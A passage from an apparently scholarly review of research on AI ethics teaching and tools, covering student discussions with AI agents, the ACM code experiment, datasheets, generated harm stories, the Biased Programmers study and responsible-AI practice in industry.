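The students rated their human peers above all three agents for contribution, diversity of ideas and influence on their thinking. The agents seldom disagreed unless a student flatly rejected a value, for example by claiming that engineers need not care about ethics. Students also complained that the agents offered opinions without explaining their reasoning.

Students judged the agents' mistakes harshly. When the social welfare agent suggested putting an LED in a contact lens, a student trusted it less, but said the same idea from a human social welfare student would have been understandable. This limits the use of such agents for practising conversations with people from other fields, because students may dismiss a weak argument as a software fault instead of answering it.

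Yet the students directed 59 of their 74 questions, or about 80%, to the agents. If they had spread their questions evenly, the share would have been 60%, because each student could question three agents but only two other students. They found it easier to question an agent than to risk seeming confrontational to a person. One admitted that asking an agent about an idea it shared with another student gave only "about 80% of the answer."

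This makes the exercise more comfortable but removes some of the practice that engineers need. The tester on the fall-sensor team already finds it hard to challenge the lead engineer, and questioning a polite agent would not prepare her for that. Some students did benefit when an agent held to an unpopular view. One student kept wondering whether Yeon-Su would be satisfied with a proposed solution. A better design might have the agents raise such objections, then require the students to answer one another.

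### Ethics modules in computing courses

*Value Cards* and the digital Judgment Call each fit into a single class session, as do many of the ethics modules that universities now add to technical courses. In Embedded EthiCS, a programme that began at Harvard, instructors choose an ethical issue related to a computer science course, teach the concepts behind it and run a debate or discussion. Other instructors build the ethics into the coding, as in one assignment that Seo and colleagues describe, where students look for the safest path instead of the shortest.

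Such an assignment can make a value judgement visible in a few lines of code. Suppose a walking app offers two routes, one of 1,000 metres with 600 unlit and another of 1,200 metres that is fully lit. The program could choose the route with the lowest value of:

cost = length + λ × unlit length

The program rates the two routes equally when λ is one third. It chooses the dark route if λ is lower and the lit route if λ is higher. An instructor can check whether the code works, but no test can show that 0.3 is the wrong value for λ. To find out whether students' judgement improved, the instructor would have to ask them to defend their choice of λ to someone who walks home at night and to someone who struggles to walk the extra 200 metres.

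Many evaluations don't measure whether people reason differently afterward. Shen and colleagues cite a Stanford course that combined philosophy, political science and computer science, and students reportedly responded strongly to the mixture. That is a reason to offer the course again, but it doesn't show that anyone's reasoning changed. Seo and colleagues cite research that found some ethics teaching too focused on compliance and rare disasters, as if every problem had one correct answer. Students taught this way might do well on a test of rules and still not know how to decide when two good reasons conflict.

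A university that teaches the same course in several sections could run a controlled trial of a module fairly cheaply. It would give the module to a random half of the sections early in the term, test the students in every section, and then give the module to the rest.

### Knowledge, sensitivity and judgement

Besides ethical sensitivity, teaching can improve knowledge, which is what a student can state or calculate, and judgement, which is weighing the reasons well. The best evidence for each of the three comes from different people, over different periods:

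| | What moved | For whom | When researchers last measured it | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Quiz on error rates | 53 students of human-AI interaction | A week later | None without model cards |
| Sensitivity | Self-ratings | 45 science and engineering students | Straight after the session | None |
| Judgement | Reasons in discussions and essays | 704 children | End of the school year | Randomly assigned |
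| Judgement | Stage of moral reasoning | Pupils in Blatt and Kohlberg's classes | A year later | Yes |

The strongest evidence is on judgement, but it comes from long programmes for children. The evidence on machine learning comes from short sessions with students. None of these groups was made up of practitioners.

A gain in one of the three also doesn't reliably predict gains in the others, because they respond to different teaching. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, a meta-analysis of courses on responsible research, pools 75 effect sizes from 30 studies published between 1990 and early 2020 and analyses each type of outcome separately. Learners gained more knowledge when they worked individually and when they discussed and applied ethical standards. For the other outcomes, successful courses tended not to cover standards. Overall, courses were most effective when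 they involved learners emotionally in working out how to deal with a problem. Courses that relied mainly on intellectual debate about ethical problems, which many teachers regard as the best method, were significantly less effective.

This favours exercises in which people have a part to play, such as writing a review as an angry carer, over a detached discussion of principles. The support is indirect because the courses were about research conduct and the comparison was between whole courses rather than single exercises. The persona cards also show that emotionally involved students may become so busy defending a character that they stop listening.

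Self-rated sensitivity needs the most caution. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* cites evidence that training in research ethics can make people overconfident about handling problems. The intervention it tested did not have the hoped-for effect and, if anything, seemed to encourage people to rationalise. An engineer who feels more ethical after a session might therefore check less carefully, yet still score higher on a questionnaire about awareness.

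Better judgement may not change behaviour either. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of students' donations to charity. They suggested no overall effect of ethics teaching, but he thought the research too limited to support a firm conclusion. He, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer later found an effect in an experiment where some students read about and discussed the ethics of eating meat, while others did the same for charitable giving. The share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The students could act on their conclusions at the next meal, whereas people who build machine learning systems may need a manager's approval or have to miss a deadline.

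## Do ethics tools change what engineers notice and build?

Researchers have tested a few ethics tools on professional and trainee software developers. Some studies measured what participants said they would do in a written case, and others measured what they noticed in a dataset or in their own project. One large experiment measured the code participants wrote.

### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

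The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and in 2018 updated it for the first time since 1992. The ACM intends the code as a basis for ethical decisions, and *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it works as one.

The researchers first tried to collect dilemmas through pilot interviews, but concluded that people might not remember the ethical decisions they had made at work or might not want to discuss them face to face. They then searched the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and found 82 relevant posts by programmers, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. From these posts and an older study of business students, they wrote 21 short vignettes, tested them on nine graduate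 students, and kept 11. They preferred vignettes on which the graduate students disagreed, because people can answer easy questions without a code of ethics.

The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. All imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

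The code made no statistically significant difference to any vignette, among students or professionals. Two of the vignettes resemble well-known scandals:

| | Students with code | Students without | Professionals with code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would write software that cheats an official test | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 |
| Would stay late instead of copying company data to a personal drive | 27 of 29 | 32 of 34 | 41 of 49 | 47 of 56 |

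The code could still have had a modest effect. With groups of 49 and 56, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points, so it could easily have missed the effect of a code that changed one in ten professionals' minds. The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that general appeal. Of the earlier studies in other fields that McNamara and colleagues cite, six found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two found no significant effect.

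The biggest gap among the professionals was on a vignette about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code and 50% of those without it chose the first option. But across 22 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one gap that unlikely about 40% of the time, and students with and without the code hardly differed in their answers to the same vignette.

A news story may have had more influence than the code. The vignette about cheating a test resembles the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen cars kept their emissions within legal limits only when their software detected an inspection. When asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the scandal. None of them would have written software to cheat the test, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might decide differently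 if they saw how their choices resemble notorious ones.

However, students' knowledge of the Volkswagen scandal was not randomly assigned. Those who remembered it may have already cared more about such issues, or may have known which answer was expected. All the answers were also about imagined behaviour at a company where refusing carried no penalty.

### Do datasheets help engineers notice problems?

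Readers of a vignette know there is a decision to make, but engineers at work have to notice that for themselves. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) studied whether a datasheet helps them notice. In a datasheet, the people who collected a dataset answer standard questions about it, such as where the data came from, whom it describes and what it should not be used for.

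Boyd gave 23 people who worked with or were studying machine learning a fictional assignment in which a chain of jewellery shops wanted face recognition software to identify repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. Participants had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use a set of 171 photographs, while thinking aloud. Boyd deliberately chose an unbalanced set, in which about 89% of the pictures showed people who appeared white and 71% showed men.

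Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet. It disclosed that the photographs reflected the mostly white and male users of the website they came from, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their publication. Boyd did not mention ethics during the task. The interview afterwards began with general questions and ended with direct ones about ethical or legal issues.

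| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| During the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

During the task, 64% of the engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue, compared with 33% of those without one. With so few participants, a gap at least this large would occur about 22% of the time even if datasheets made no difference.

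The recordings are more persuasive than the count. Of the seven people who had a datasheet and raised an issue during the task, four first did so while reading the datasheet. One highlighted the answer about confidentiality and asked, "So the subjects didn't give permission?" Another stopped at a phrase about "basic demographic representativeness" and began talking about image software's trouble with skin tones. The one participant who never mentioned an issue had a datasheet but didn't open it.

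Twenty-two of the 23 participants named an ethical issue by the end, so most already had the knowledge they needed. The datasheet prompted some of them to use it earlier. A colleague who asks "Do you see any ethical problems here?" might work as well, if they remember to ask before the team trains the model.

A datasheet also directs attention to the data. Boyd had deliberately included another problem in the assignment itself, since software for detecting "suspicious behaviour" can get people punished for things they have not done. The datasheet didn't mention this problem, and few participants raised it. They most often raised unbalanced training data.

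Two participants with datasheets thought about the police and came to opposite conclusions. One wanted to support law enforcement as a law-abiding citizen and found the project morally acceptable. The other imagined prejudiced officers confronting an innocent shopper who was reaching for a wallet. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so participants in both groups may have been unusually alert to race and policing.

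### What happens when nobody has to read the document?

Ten of Boyd's 11 participants opened the datasheet, but they were volunteers in a study. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI means responsible AI) describes how engineers treated similar documents at one technology organisation. In 2023 the researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions there. The organisation's dedicated responsible AI team wrote templates and training materials, coached the data scientists and followed their progress.

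The data scientists largely ignored the templates. One filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. A developer said she would use them only if the organisation made her. Responsible AI came up once in the project meetings, in passing.

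When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project." The researchers suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. People who have mostly read about bias by race and gender may conclude that a project involving neither has no ethical problems, and overlook privacy and safety. The study covered one organisation, and the researchers worked from notes because they could not record, but it shows that good coaching and detailed templates can fail even when used together.

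Results from volunteers are also harder to apply to engineers who aren't already looking for problems. Farsight, a 2024 tool, is designed for people writing prompts for an AI application. It shows them news reports about related systems, along with harms that their own application might cause. Such a tool may well help someone who is already looking for problems, but according to *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, earlier evaluations of responsible AI tools did not control for participants' motivation.

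### Do vivid stories work better?

The same researchers then tried to reach people who were not already committed to responsible AI. They wrote software that takes a description of someone's project and generates stories about harm the project might cause. In one story, a system for scheduling lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the one disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

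The language model GPT-4o first lists people the project could affect, including some its developers would probably forget. It writes a story for each combination of person and type of harm, then rewrites the stories to make them less predictable. The software groups similar stories and samples from the smallest groups, which should contain the most unusual ones. After adding concrete detail, it picks the two stories with the worst consequences.

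For comparison, the researchers had the same model write ordinary stories of about the same length from a single prompt. Raters, mostly GPT-4o itself with some human checks, judged 78% of the vivid stories surprising, against 35% of the ordinary ones. All the vivid stories were concrete, compared with 2% of the ordinary ones, but fewer were relevant to the project (89% against 98%).

The experiment had 29 participants. To avoid attracting only enthusiasts, the researchers advertised a study of model evaluation and screened out people who expressed a strong interest in responsible AI. Even so, five participants turned out to be committed advocates. Everyone looked for possible harms in their own project twice, using two sections of Microsoft's responsible AI assessment in random order. They saw stories only the second time, when some participants saw two ordinary stories and the rest saw two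 vivid ones.

| Average per person | Ordinary group, no stories | Ordinary group, with stories | Vivid group, no stories | Vivid group, with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm | 1.23 | 0.31 new | 0.81 | 1.38 new |
| Subcategories of harm | 1.38 | 0.54 new | 1.06 | 1.88 new |

The vivid stories roughly tripled the time people spent and led them to list about one more harm each. Ordinary stories had almost no effect, so showing people examples isn't enough by itself. The differences between the groups in time and in new categories remained after the researchers adjusted for experience, prior commitment and the order of the sections.

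Both kinds of story had about 175 words, so reading time doesn't explain the gap. Participants with ordinary stories mostly skimmed them, and one asked whether they could just copy and paste the most relevant ones. Participants with vivid stories tended to dispute them. One participant, who worked on code generation, first said that societal harms in that field were very low, and listed none in two minutes. The same person called a vivid story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", then admitted that the software could work worse on code written by people who don't use English.

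Every participant worked without stories first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of each group's change, though this applies equally to both groups. Participants also thought aloud while a researcher listened, which probably made them more thorough than they would be alone.

Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had seen vivid stories reported actions such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, checking training data for safety, and updating a product's terms to describe its safeguards. None of the three who had seen ordinary stories reported a concrete change to a product, though one had shared ideas from the session with the company's responsible AI team. People who had done something were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked the products.

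### Are more harms the important harms?

This experiment counts every category of harm equally, however likely or serious, so an engineer would get the same credit for a remote possibility as for a fault that is already hurting users.

This is a real concern because the method of choosing stories favours severe consequences and unusual plots and includes no estimate of how likely an event is. Suppose the fall-sensor company has 20,000 customers, each of whom falls once every two years on average, and the sensor misses 3% of falls. It would then miss 300 falls a year, or almost one a day. Suppose also that a burglar uses the app to find an empty flat once every five years. A gripping story about the burglar could lead the team to spend a month on passwords while the sensor keeps missing falls at the same rate.

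Participants may also have taken some harms straight from the stories. The software builds its stories from a list of harm types, so a person can add one or two categories just by writing down the point of each story. The researchers could have tested whether people had become better at noticing harms by giving them a third task without stories, preferably a few weeks later.

On the other hand, a rare harm can be important, and people are bad at thinking of ones they have never heard of. Listing any plausible harm is also progress for someone who would otherwise leave the form blank. All five people in the vivid group who listed nothing in the first task listed something in the second. The stories made little visible difference to the committed advocates, who were already engaged with the exercise.

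For a better measure, a separate panel that includes people the system affects could rank a project's possible harms by likelihood and severity. Researchers could then count how many of the top ten each participant finds, and measure how much time participants spend on harms the panel considers negligible. Teams can do a rough version themselves by noting, for each harm, how many people it might affect, how badly, and what evidence they have.

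People may need as much help with judging problems as with finding them. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tested an AI shopping assistant. They found more failures with help from AI agents, but they often accepted the agents' assessments with little change.

### An experiment with working code

A team can list every harm correctly and still write a biased program, so Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, measured the programs themselves. They asked each of about 400 engineers to write a program that predicted people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information in a job application. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 new people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The true scores came from an international survey of adults' skills, so the researchers could check every prediction.

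About four fifths of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework. These students averaged 1.2 years of work experience, and 31% had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged almost four years' experience. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had planned for 200 freelancers in the trial's public registration, so the results reflect newcomers to the field more than they might have with all 200.

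The researchers assigned each engineer at random to one of four groups, or "arms":

| Arm | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Representative | None |
| 2 (control) | Skewed against women | None |
| 3 | Skewed against women | A short reminder that the data might be biased |
| 4 | Skewed against women | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the data |

The skewed data described real people, but the selection was misleading and fitted the stereotype that women are worse at mathematics. For example, if half of 1,000 women score highly and a sample includes all 500 low scorers but only 100 of the high scorers, high scorers make up 17% of the women in the data instead of 50%. A program trained on that sample will learn to underrate women. It will still look accurate if an engineer tests it on part of the same sample, which is the usual check.

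Representative data did the most to reduce bias in the engineers' predictions, and about a third of the benefit came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to rewards, which the researchers had also varied at random. Cowgill and colleagues explain this as an economic effect, since an extra hour of work improves a program more when the data are good.

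#### Why a reminder can improve accuracy without reducing bias

The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance and not their bias. Bias is the average error in one direction, and variance is the scatter around that average. A common measure of total error combines the two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose five women would each score 260, and a program predicts 230, 270, 240, 220 and 240. The average prediction is 240, so the bias is −20. The variance is 280, and the mean squared error is 400 + 280 = 680. A more careful engineer's program predicts 238, 244, 240, 236 and 242. Its variance is 8, so the mean squared error falls by 40%, to 408, but the program still underrates these women by 20 points on average.

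These numbers are invented, but they show how a company could misread a successful reminder. Accuracy rises, but the women are no better off as a group. The reminder may have made engineers more careful in general, which would help with random mistakes but not with people who are missing from the data.

#### Why the guide did worse than the reminder

The guide explained how to correct for a skewed sample, for example by giving more weight to the kinds of people it leaves out. Engineers who understood the advice reduced bias. But most didn't follow it, and the group's programs were worse overall than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

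This result is discouraging for anyone who writes technical guidance, because the fourth arm had everything the third had and more. Trying to apply an unfamiliar method may have taken time away from ordinary testing. The success of those who understood the guide is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers could randomize only who received the guide, and engineers who grasp a new method quickly may write better programs anyway.

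#### Did it matter who wrote the program?

Cowgill and colleagues also tested whether biased programmers cause biased predictions. In one check, they submitted pairs of imaginary candidates to the programs, identical except for gender. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs.

They did find a different advantage in mixed teams. Programs written by two men were more likely to make the same mistakes, so averaging their predictions cancelled fewer errors. If two programs have errors with the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore reduces the variance by 10% when the correlation is 0.8 and by 30% when it is 0.4.

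The published four-page summary describes these findings in words and omits the size of most effects. It shows which kinds of help worked better in this experiment, but not whether the gains would justify the cost to a company.

### Is noticing easier to change than deciding?

Vivid stories made engineers list more kinds of harm, and datasheets may have made them notice problems sooner, while the ACM code barely changed their decisions. Ethics tools therefore seem to change what engineers notice more than what they decide, but these studies compared different tools as well as different outcomes. The ACM code is a set of general principles, whereas each vivid story was about the participant's own project. A vivid story might change decisions too, as the answers about Dieselgate hint, and reading the code might not help engineers notice problems.

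The experiment with working code is better evidence because it tested several kinds of help on the same task. Engineers in the third arm knew that their data might be biased, but their predictions were still about as biased as before. Correcting the bias required a method that most of them didn't know and were slow to adopt. Better data helped even engineers who had never thought about bias. A company with a limited budget might therefore do more good by paying for representative data than by warning its engineers about the data they have, at least when the problem is a skewed sample.

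The engineers in that experiment faced no ethical dilemma. The researchers graded or paid them for accuracy on a representative population, so a program that stopped underrating women would also have scored better. Most engineers still failed to remove the bias. A team choosing between Models 3 and 4 in *Value Cards* has a harder task, because narrowing the gaps requires a trade-off.

None of these studies asked engineers to make that kind of choice. A fairly cheap experiment could randomly assign engineers a vivid story about a wrongly flagged defendant, one about a missed reoffender, or no story, then ask them to choose one of the eight models and explain why. If engineers simply chose the model that would have helped the person in their story, the stories would have changed their decisions without improving their judgement.

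## What decides whether a discussion changes a product?

An engineer who decides that Model 4 is fairer than Model 3 usually can't release it alone. Someone else controls the schedule and the budget, and they may have missed the discussion. In technology companies, that person is often the product manager, who coordinates the engineers, designers and others working on a product.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees' colleagues generally liked the idea of ethics work but resisted when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Ethics staff could not require changes, so they had to persuade people, and a team under pressure could tell them, "We don't have time for this."

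For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. The managers tended to see themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders rather than making their own ethical decisions. Some, mostly at larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethical issues. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this."

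A concern can therefore disappear without anyone rejecting it. At the fall-sensor company, the tester may expect the product manager to decide about the movement log. The product manager may assume the lawyers have approved it, and the lawyers may never have heard of it.

### What Could Go Wrong?

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what makes people feel free to raise a concern. They borrowed the phrase "license to critique" from research on corporate sustainability standards, and use it to mean feeling able to raise any ethical concern, including one that no guideline mentions. A standard can make it easier to raise the issues it lists while making other concerns seem illegitimate. For example, a fairness checklist might help the tester ask whether the sensor misses more falls among some groups of people, but her colleagues could treat a question about selling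 it to landlords as off topic.

Many companies were reluctant to let the researchers observe real discussions of this kind, because such discussions involve trade secrets and legal risks. The researchers instead asked four existing groups, 16 people in all, to play a card game called What Could Go Wrong?

| Group | Players |
|---|---|
| Developers of AI hardware for factories, at a multinational based in the US | 5 |
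| Ethics reviewers at the same company | 3 |
| Research and development staff at a European streaming company | 4 |
| Activists concerned with policing and prison technology in their city | 4 |

In each round, a prompt card names an automated technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Every player except the "Card Czar" adds a response card with a type of user, an event or an odd circumstance, such as a blind user, random crashes or locusts. The group discusses what could go wrong, and the Card Czar picks the winning card. Each group played three to eight rounds in an hour and a half. In individual interviews afterward, 15 of the 16 players compared the game with ethics discussions at work.

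### "Out of scope"

People at work could dismiss a concern as out of scope without claiming it was wrong. One participant described colleagues who wouldn't discuss how large language models affect the climate because the company had told them to use the models. Engineers sometimes called a possible harm an "edge case" that would never happen. Discussions also tended to move quickly to technical fixes, which left little room to ask whether the company should build the system at all.

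The companies' ethics procedures could narrow the discussion further. At the streaming company, internal tools focused more on specific questions, such as whether a model used protected demographic information, than on wider effects on society.

Every team has to limit what it discusses. The fall-sensor team, for example, can't settle national energy policy in a design meeting. But when a team calls a concern "out of scope", it should pass the concern to someone who can deal with it. Widder and colleagues found that people often used the phrase as a polite way to end the conversation.

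People also adjusted what they said depending on who was present. During the game, one participant talked about the surveillance software on company laptops but would not have done so in front of managers. Another, who had no engineering background, said she doubted her own judgement when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong. She had also been told she was "too negative at work" and was saving her disagreements for the issues she cared about most.

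How freely people speak depends on more than whether their manager is present, so removing the manager is only a partial solution. The ethics reviewers played with their manager and said they could speak freely. The activists had no boss in the room, but one still felt pressure to make serious, critical points because the others were so critical.

### Why a good game may leave the product unchanged

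The random cards led players to discuss subjects they didn't usually raise. When "random crashes" came up, one of the factory developers told his colleagues that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never mentioned this before, although they often discussed safety.

Players felt free to speak partly because nothing depended on what they said. One had seen people in ethics training discuss imaginary systems openly but become defensive about their own projects. Another expected resistance if the game became a compulsory step before launch. One player said the session had shown her "who my allies are in this fight." Widder and colleagues conclude that games are unlikely to change products directly but can help people find allies for later.

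This conclusion is plausible, and the researchers had little reason to underrate the game, since one of them, Nikolas Martelaro, had co-designed it. But they did not follow any product after the session, and relied on what 16 people said, all of whom had already discussed AI ethics with their groups. The result may also depend on the game. Judgment Call is about the team's own product and ends with proposed solutions, which could make the discussion easier to act on but also make players more defensive.

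It is hard to make one session as free as a game and as binding as an official checklist. A team could instead play the game first, then enter the two or three most serious concerns in its official review. The tester could mention the log informally during the game, and someone would later have to answer her in writing.

### Whom do toolkits expect to do the work?

Wong and colleagues looked for the same problem in the toolkits. In May and June 2021 they searched research papers and Google, as a practitioner might, and found 57 candidates, of which they read 27 closely. Technology companies had produced or helped to produce 16 of the 27, and 11 included open-source code. They examined how each toolkit described ethical problems, who was supposed to deal with them, and how.

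The designers of most toolkits gave this work to technical practitioners and assumed they had the power to change the system. Deon, a program that adds an ethics checklist to data science projects, is meant to remind developers who "have influence over how data science gets done". The design company IDEO's AI ethics cards recommend that all team members feel empowered to call for a pause, but such advice doesn't give a junior employee any power. Only one of the 27, the Design Ethically toolkit, included resources for organising in the workplace. Another, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, has questions that community groups can put to officials and software vendors, so developers don't have to start the discussion.

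A typical toolkit would help the fall-sensor tester describe the privacy risk of the log, but it would help much less when the lead engineer replies that the launch date is fixed. Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkits support more non-technical work, such as identifying and interviewing the people a system affects, and help those people understand technical results. They also want toolkits to treat ethics as a matter for collective action. A toolkit could include an exercise for working out who has power over a decision, or advice on acting together through a union.

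The researchers studied what the toolkits contain, not how people use them, and a company might provide the missing support in other ways. Technology companies are also unlikely to publish toolkits with much advice on organising against managers, so that advice will probably have to come from unions, universities and campaign groups.

### Can a toolkit help someone with little authority?

Defenders of toolkits can reply that a tool doesn't have to do the whole job. A fairness library that measures a gap correctly is useful if someone else has the authority to act on the result. Wong and colleagues largely accept this, and suggest that practitioners combine toolkits with other kinds of support rather than abandon them.

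A toolkit can also provide a shared vocabulary, which helps the tester much as an official checklist does. If the company has adopted privacy as a principle, she can ask how the log complies with it. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that when leaders set the tone, it "frees everyone else in the organization to say the thing they're worried about."

However, some experienced ethics workers avoid the vocabulary of ethics. One whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This works when the ethical problem is also a fault that customers would notice, such as a sensor that misses falls. It works less well for the log, because the daughter who pays for the sensor likes checking on her mother. The tester would need a principle that the company will follow even when customers would prefer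 something else.

### What 161 studies say about industry

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of practitioners, published from 2019 to August 2025. The lead author, Wesley Deng, also led the 2022 study in which researchers watched practitioners try out fairness libraries.

The review found progress. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative. Since 2023, more studies have described regular testing procedures and specialised jobs. More practitioners use toolkits in their daily work, whereas participants in earlier studies had often never heard of them. Some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

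More than 120 of the papers reported that practitioners lacked knowledge or training, and more than 120 reported that companies put other AI development work first. Over 100 found that the available tools and guidelines were too general for the product or stage of work. For example, a team building a chatbot needs to evaluate whole conversations, which most fairness libraries can't do. Start-ups had particular difficulty finding time and money for ethics work.

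These are counts of papers, not companies, so they don't show what share of the industry has a given problem. The apparent progress also rests partly on comparing different people in different years. One study avoided this by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important, but this was their impression, not a measurement of what their companies did.

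The methods explain why the literature is better at describing obstacles than at showing how to remove them:

| Method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 |
| Surveys | 28 |
| Workshops | 26 |
| Observing and questioning people as they work | 3 |
| Controlled experiments | 2 |

Some studies used more than one method. The interview studies had 27 participants on average.

Only nine papers included participants from Asia. The review gives conflicting figures for the United States (about 80% of papers in one place and 38% in another), but Western practitioners clearly dominate. Few of the studies focus on generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may create different problems.

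They also found too little research on product managers, executives, lawyers, compliance staff and the people who buy AI systems for their organisations. This gap is serious because these people often decide whether to delay a launch or pay for a change. An engineer can report that a manager rejected a proposal, but may not know what other pressures the manager faced.

### Ethics washing or weak effort?

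Some critics accuse companies of "ethics washing", or using ethical activity to deflect criticism without changing their products or priorities. This is difficult to judge from outside, because an insincere programme and an honest but weak one can both produce a list of principles, a few workshops and an unchanged product.

Ali and colleagues draw on research on organisations to distinguish announced policies that a company's staff don't follow from those that staff follow but that don't achieve their purpose. Suppose the fall-sensor company advertises that it reviews every product with Judgment Call. The advertisement is false if no team has played the game. If every team plays but the products never change, the company has kept its promise, but the reviews aren't protecting anyone.

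The second failure could still be honest. A good way to investigate is to look at recommendations that require a sacrifice. Suppose the teams made 40 recommendations in a year, and the company adopted 27 of the 30 easy ones but none of the ten that would have delayed a launch. This would show how far the company's commitment goes in practice, but not its motive, since the ten proposals might have been poor or badly argued. The company's response to these figures would reveal more about its motive. An honest company would find out why the ten had failed, and would either strengthen the reviews or stop advertising them as protection. If it changed nothing and kept advertising them, the charge of ethics washing would be fair.

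Outsiders can rarely see such records. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. An auditor with one rejected recommendation out of 50 would count towards that figure, so it doesn't show how often companies ignore advice.

Even when the charge is true of a company, it can be unfair to its staff. The ethics workers in these interviews sometimes got products changed by finding allies and persuading managers, although their employers gave them little support.

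#### When everyone has a good cause

If insincerity were the main problem, organisations with a strong ethical purpose should do much better. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who develop, study or oversee AI systems for fighting human trafficking. The interviewees worked in settings that included law enforcement, business, research and survivor support.

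Some concerns shaped what teams built. The designers of a chatbot for possible victims of exploitation assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so they included a quick-exit button, required no account, and had each session reset after two hours of inactivity. Frontline staff on another project wanted photographs of workers to help tell apart people with similar names, but the team decided not to collect them because they could put the workers at risk.

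Other concerns went no further. One participant, working on security tools, objected that a model that prioritizes women and children can never rate a man as highly vulnerable, but few people took up the alternative. Another wanted to work closely with the future users of a tool for detecting forced labour, but had neither the money nor the contacts to do so, and lost motivation. A third thought ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied a technology, not of those who built it.

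The participants also disagreed about what was right. The chatbot's designers saw data that could identify someone as a danger to that person, while an investigator saw similar data as a way to find victims and gave privacy much less weight. The study relies on participants' accounts of their work, and the researchers did not check the systems. Still, it suggests that good intentions are not enough to settle value conflicts or to act on a decision.

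### What makes follow-through more likely?

Researchers have proposed many remedies, but the evidence for them varies:

| Condition | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Committed leaders and a written policy | Interviews, and an association in a survey of 303 people |
| Rewards for responsible work | Interviews, and an association with some practices in the same survey |
| Time, and an early start | Practitioners' accounts |
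| Regulation | Practitioners' accounts and differences between countries |
| A named decision-maker | Mostly proposed |
| A recorded decision with reasons | Mostly proposed |

The survey by Smith and colleagues has the most precise figures. People who reported committed leaders, principles or a policy on generative AI at work were more likely to report each of eight responsible practices, after adjustment for industry and company size. The largest association, with an odds ratio of 14.44, was between having a policy and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The paper's summary describes some practices as "up to fourteen times more likely", but an odds ratio of 14.44 does not mean that a practice is fourteen times as probable.

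The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). If 3% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, their odds would be 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 14.44 gives odds of about 0.45, or a probability of 31%, so people with a policy would be about ten times as likely to do the testing. If 10% did it without a policy, the same odds ratio would give 62%, or about six times as likely.

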